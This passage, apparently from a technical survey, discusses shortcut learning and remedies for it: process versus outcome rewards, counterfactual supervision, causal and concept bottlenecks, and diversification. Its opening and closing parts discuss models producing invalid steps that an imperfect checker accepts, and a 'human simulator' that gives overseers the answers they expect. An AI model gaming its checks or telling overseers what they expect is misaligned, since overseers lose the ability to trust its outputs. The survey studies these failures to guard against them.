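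The third theorem, on process rewards, assumes that a model using the shortcut can't produce valid steps, so such a model can't earn the highest process reward. The harder question is whether the model could produce invalid steps that the checker accepts. Chen and colleagues say that an imperfect checker is good enough if its errors don't coincide with the model's shortcuts. Reinforcement learning may make that condition hard to maintain, because it rewards the model for finding steps where they do coincide.

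### Mathematics with changed rules

The experiment supports process rewards better than the theorems do. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite 472 problems from the standard MATH collection so that each prompt changed a rule, for example by putting addition before multiplication. An answer counted as correct only if it followed the new rule. The shortcut is to apply the usual rule, which the models know from pretraining.

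| Model | Reward | Original problems | Changed rules | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9% | 58.7% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1% | 73.4% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8% | 36.8% | 77% |

The models trained with process rewards were less than 2 points better on the original problems, but 15 to 30 points better with changed rules. Ordinary benchmarks would not have shown most of this difference. With outcome rewards, changing the rules lowered accuracy by more points for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller one, and Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at memorising shortcuts. But both Qwen models kept about 55% of their accuracy, so the larger one may have lost more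 points only because it started higher.

The comparison doesn't include the models before either kind of training. Outcome rewards may have made the models worse at following new rules, as the theory predicts, or the models may already have had this weakness and process rewards reduced it. Chen and colleagues don't describe the training data, so it's unclear whether the process rewards covered any problems with changed rules.

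Chen and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the hidden layers, using problems in which, for example, a plus sign meant multiplication. In models trained with outcome rewards, the classifiers could identify the symbol but did little better than chance at identifying the operation. In models trained with process rewards, they identified the operation much more accurately from about the sixteenth layer onwards. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that outcome rewards prevent models from representing the reasoning. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with outcome rewards solved 43.6% of the problems with changed rules, so it must be able to represent the right operation at least some of the time. It may do so in a form that a linear classifier can't detect, or only while it writes out a solution.

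## What has to be added so that compression selects the intended feature?

Suppose one customer wants a classifier that tells cows from camels, and another wants one that tells pasture from desert. If every cow in their photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, both customers can supply the same photographs with the same labels. They will then get the same network, with or without a compression penalty, and its label for a photograph of a cow on a beach will be wrong for one of them.

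Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* about a real dataset whose labels are activities, such as climbing, and whose training photographs show each activity in one kind of place. The same data could also define a task of recognising places. A regularizer or network design may happen to favour the right feature, but the data cannot confirm that it has. Invariant risk minimization adds one kind of outside information, the environment each example came from, and other remedies add other kinds.

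### Labels for altered examples

Deng and Jia constructed two problems where the bottleneck and the invariance condition together still select the shortcut. They also prove more generally that, for linear classifiers, both constraints fail if a plane can separate the shortcut's values by label across all the training environments and the shortcut has less entropy than the intended feature in each one. Such a plane is easy to find when the shortcut has many dimensions. If each environment contributes one shortcut value per label, and there are fewer than half as many environments as dimensions, a plane can probably separate the values regardless of how they are labeled.

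Their remedy, the counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck, asks a person to label a few altered examples:

1. Train a linear encoder with a bottleneck, and split the input into the part the encoder uses and the part it ignores.
2. Make two copies of one training example. Set the used part to a large negative value in one and a large positive value in the other, and leave the ignored part alone.
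3. Ask a person to label both copies. If the labels differ, keep the encoder. If they are the same, the used part was a shortcut, so delete it from every input and start again.

In the six-value example, the encoder first picks the shortcut. If the intended feature of the chosen example is 3, it is still 3 in both copies, so the person gives them the same label and the method deletes the shortcut. In the second round, only the intended feature is left. Changing its sign changes the label, and the method stops after four labels in total.

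Compression helps here even when it picks the wrong feature. If the encoder mixed the shortcut with the intended feature, altering the mixture would change the label, and the method would stop without removing the shortcut. The proof that the method succeeds relies on the bottleneck to prevent such mixtures, and it requires only one training environment.

On an artificial problem with three environments, based on one of the two failures, the method made no test errors, while the four comparison methods had error rates between 33% and 50%. When Deng and Jia scrambled the inputs, the method's average error rose to 10% with a standard deviation of 20 points, as would happen if one run in five ended at chance. They blame such failures on using variance as a substitute for entropy. On the original Colored MNIST, the method scored 60.0%, compared with 43.8% for the bottleneck with invariance and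 9.9% for ordinary training. But Ahuja and colleagues had reported 67.7% for the bottleneck with invariance, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Photographs are harder because their encoders aren't linear, which makes it difficult to change only what the encoder uses. A person also has to be able to label the resulting picture correctly. If an encoder used the odd reflections that give away a fake diamond, the guard would call both copies "safe", and the method would delete the one feature that could expose the theft.

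### Knowledge of what causes the label

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, change what the bottleneck preserves. The ordinary objective rewards a representation for predicting Y. Theirs rewards it for controlling Y, by minimising

I(X;Z) − β I_c(Y | do(Z))

The second quantity is how many bits uncertainty about Y falls by when someone sets Z rather than observing it. To set Z to a code, they pick an input at random from those with that code and force X to take that value.

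Their main example is about mice. X records whether each of four positions in a gene has a mutation, and Y is body mass. A mutation at just one of the first two positions adds 1 unit of mass, and mutations at both add 4, or 3 if the third position also has one. The mice come from two strains, and mutations at the third and fourth positions occur in 30% of the heavier strain and 70% of the lighter one. The fourth position therefore predicts mass even though it doesn't affect it. The strain is a confounder, meaning a common cause (or something associated with one) that links the mutation to the mass.

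The two bottlenecks lead to different codes. There are 16 combinations of mutations, and with these settings an ordinary minimal sufficient representation sorts them into ten groups, because the third and fourth positions help predict the strain. A representation that keeps only what controls mass needs four groups, one each for additions of 0, 1, 3 and 4 units.

Simoes and colleagues don't have to edit any genes to find these groups. If the strain of each mouse is on record, they can compare mice within a strain and then average over the strains:

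p(y | do(x)) = Σ_s p(s) p(y | x, s)

Their method found the correct grouping in 95% of runs when it was allowed four codes and compression was given no weight. In a simpler confounded problem, where the effect depended on the sum of two inputs, it succeeded in 98%. The ordinary bottleneck failed to find the correct groupings under confounding.

The same idea would remove colour from Colored MNIST, because repainting a digit doesn't change its label, even though colour predicts the label better than shape does. But somebody has to know this about the data. In the mouse problem, they have to know that strain matters and have measured it. The formula also needs mice of each strain with each combination of mutations. If every mouse in one strain had the fourth mutation and no mouse in the other did, it would be impossible to separate the mutation's effect from the strain's. So far the method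 has worked only on small problems with discrete variables.

A causal bottleneck also wouldn't correct biases in the raters who supply the labels. If raters prefer an answer because it is longer, then making an answer longer changes their choice, so the bottleneck would keep length as a feature.

### Concepts that people have named

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as "has horns" or "has a hump", and then predicts the label from those. Each concept c_j has its own component z_j of the representation. Ordinary concept bottlenecks don't restrict the network to the chosen concepts, because the components leak other information about the input. Suppose the "horns" component is 0.91 for horned animals on grass and 0.94 for horned animals on sand. Both values mean "probably has horns", but the last stage can use the difference to distinguish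 grass from sand. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classifies this leakage as a form of shortcut learning.

With enough concepts, a network's accuracy may not depend on what the concepts are named. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear classifier can separate the classes in the original representation, it probably still can after the representation passes through random "concepts", once their number is comparable to the representation's dimension. High accuracy with that many concepts is therefore no evidence that the network used them as people understand them.

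Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the leak to the training objective, which requires z_j to predict c_j but doesn't stop it from containing anything else. Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models add a penalty on I(Z_j;X|C_j), which is Fischer's penalty on superfluous information with one concept in place of the label. In practice, for a yes-or-no concept, they add noise to z_j and penalise its squared distance from a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if absent.

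To test it, they left some properties off the list of concepts and measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the representation removed, beyond what the concepts reveal. This is the leakage reported in the table. MPI3D contains images of simple objects held by a robot arm, and the label is the object's shape.

| Penalty | MPI3D: leakage | MPI3D: accuracy | CIFAR-10: leakage | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
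|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Low | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| High | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

On MPI3D, the strongest penalty removed the leakage but also most of the accuracy. The named concepts contain little information about an object's shape, so the ordinary model must have relied on information outside them. On CIFAR-10, the penalty barely reduced leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely is still difficult on highly varied datasets.

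They suggest adding an unnamed component to hold whatever else the task needs. That should recover the accuracy, but a shortcut could then enter through this component. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such bypasses as a direct route for leakage.

More basically, the penalty can't distinguish a concept from a feature that occurs exactly when the concept does in the training set. If every horned animal there stands on grass and no other animal does, a "horns" component that detects grass predicts the concept perfectly and contains no information beyond it, so the penalty is zero. Labelling concepts helps only if the new labels separate features that the original label doesn't. For instance, labelling horns would help if some of the animals on grass had none.

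### Several hypotheses and a few labels

Diversification methods train several classifiers that all fit the training data but rely on different features, and a person chooses among them later.

Training the same network repeatedly from different random starting points doesn't make it select the intended feature. Teney and colleagues made collages of four images, one each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house numbers. In training, each of the four images predicted the label. They trained 32 ordinary networks, and all of them used only the MNIST digit. They then trained 32 networks together, with a penalty for aligned input gradients, which show what each network's output is sensitive to. The best network for each part of the collage scored 95.6% on MNIST, 81.8% on the house numbers, 69.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 61.1% on CIFAR-10. The ordinary networks scored about 50% on the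 last three. This kind of network could reach at most 68.7% on CIFAR-10.

DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), trains one network with two or more final stages, called heads. Each head learns to predict the training labels, and a penalty on the mutual information between the heads' predictions makes them independent on unlabelled images from the new setting. Independence works better than simple disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer on the new images would be using the same feature. A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. If one head has learned to use the animal and the other the ground, one labelled image of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them.

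DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy on a version of Waterbirds without any birds on the "wrong" background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. It also beat last-layer retraining while using four labelled images from the new setting instead of 128. Retraining can only use features the network already has, while the disagreement penalty pushes the network to learn a second one. This may be why DivDis scored over 75% at telling cars from trucks when a handwritten 0 or 1 perfectly predicted the label, the kind of task on which last-layer retraining had recovered least.

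Diversification conflicts with compression. When the animal and the ground are perfectly correlated in training, a minimal sufficient representation holds only one bit, so two heads that read that bit and fit the training labels must agree on every input. Diversification only works if the representation keeps both features.

DivDis also needs the right unlabelled images. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that it works best when the shortcut and the true label are unrelated in those images. If the two agree in 75% of the images, the correct head would share 0.19 bits of information with the shortcut head, so the penalty pushes the second head away from the correct answer. The method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022) rewards disagreement itself, and does best when the shortcut is always wrong in the unlabelled images.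 Moving away from the ideal mix lowered either method's accuracy by up to 30 points.

The choice of network matters too. Replacing the best pretrained network with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and accuracy on ImageNet was a poor guide to which would do well. Training up to five heads instead of two didn't close the gap. Benoit and colleagues give a theoretical reason not to expect much from sheer numbers. For n test images with two possible labels, they prove that there is a set of 2n − 1 classifiers in which every pair disagrees on at least half the images and none is right more than half the time. So diversity works only if the intended feature is among the first few that the network would find anyway. (Teney and colleagues did get better results with more models, up to 96, but they too offer no guarantee that any of them will be robust.)

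More recent work has not removed these limits. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports beating ordinary ensembles on larger image classifiers, but describes those ensembles as a surprisingly strong baseline. It also finds that ensembles of small language models do better on shifted data than single larger models. According to the paper, the field still lacks a way to select subsets of the training data that lead to different solutions. Concentrating on difficult examples either gave the same solutions as an ordinary ensemble or ran into spurious correlations.

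Some researchers now use disagreement as a warning instead of a way to find the intended feature. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) turns one trained network into a family of networks that agree on familiar data but can disagree elsewhere. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several heads on a frozen network to detect unfamiliar satellite images, and argues that without an explicit reward for disagreement, the heads can end up making nearly the same predictions. Using disagreement as a warning is an easier goal, because a system that detects that the training data don't settle a case can pass it to a person without identifying the right answer.

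### What a person has to know in advance

| Remedy | Needed before training | Needed later |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual supervision | A way to alter one part of an example and leave the rest alone | Correct labels for a few altered examples |
| Causal bottleneck | Which variables confound the input and the label, with measurements of them | Nothing |
| Minimal concept bottleneck | A complete list of relevant concepts, and labels for each | Nothing |
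| Diversification | Unlabelled examples in which the shortcut and the intended feature come apart | Correct labels for a few of those examples |

The causal and concept methods require the most knowledge at the start, and a mistake in that knowledge goes into the model unnoticed. Counterfactual supervision and diversification both produce examples that expose the shortcut, so a developer can use them without having considered that a model might identify cows by the grass around them. The developer only has to recognise a cow in an unusual picture.

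That is easy for cows but not for the vault. There, two heads might well become the direct translator and the human simulator, and their disagreement would be a useful warning. But a guard who had to choose between them would pick the simulator, because its answers match his own. Process rewards would help only if the steps were easier to judge than the result.
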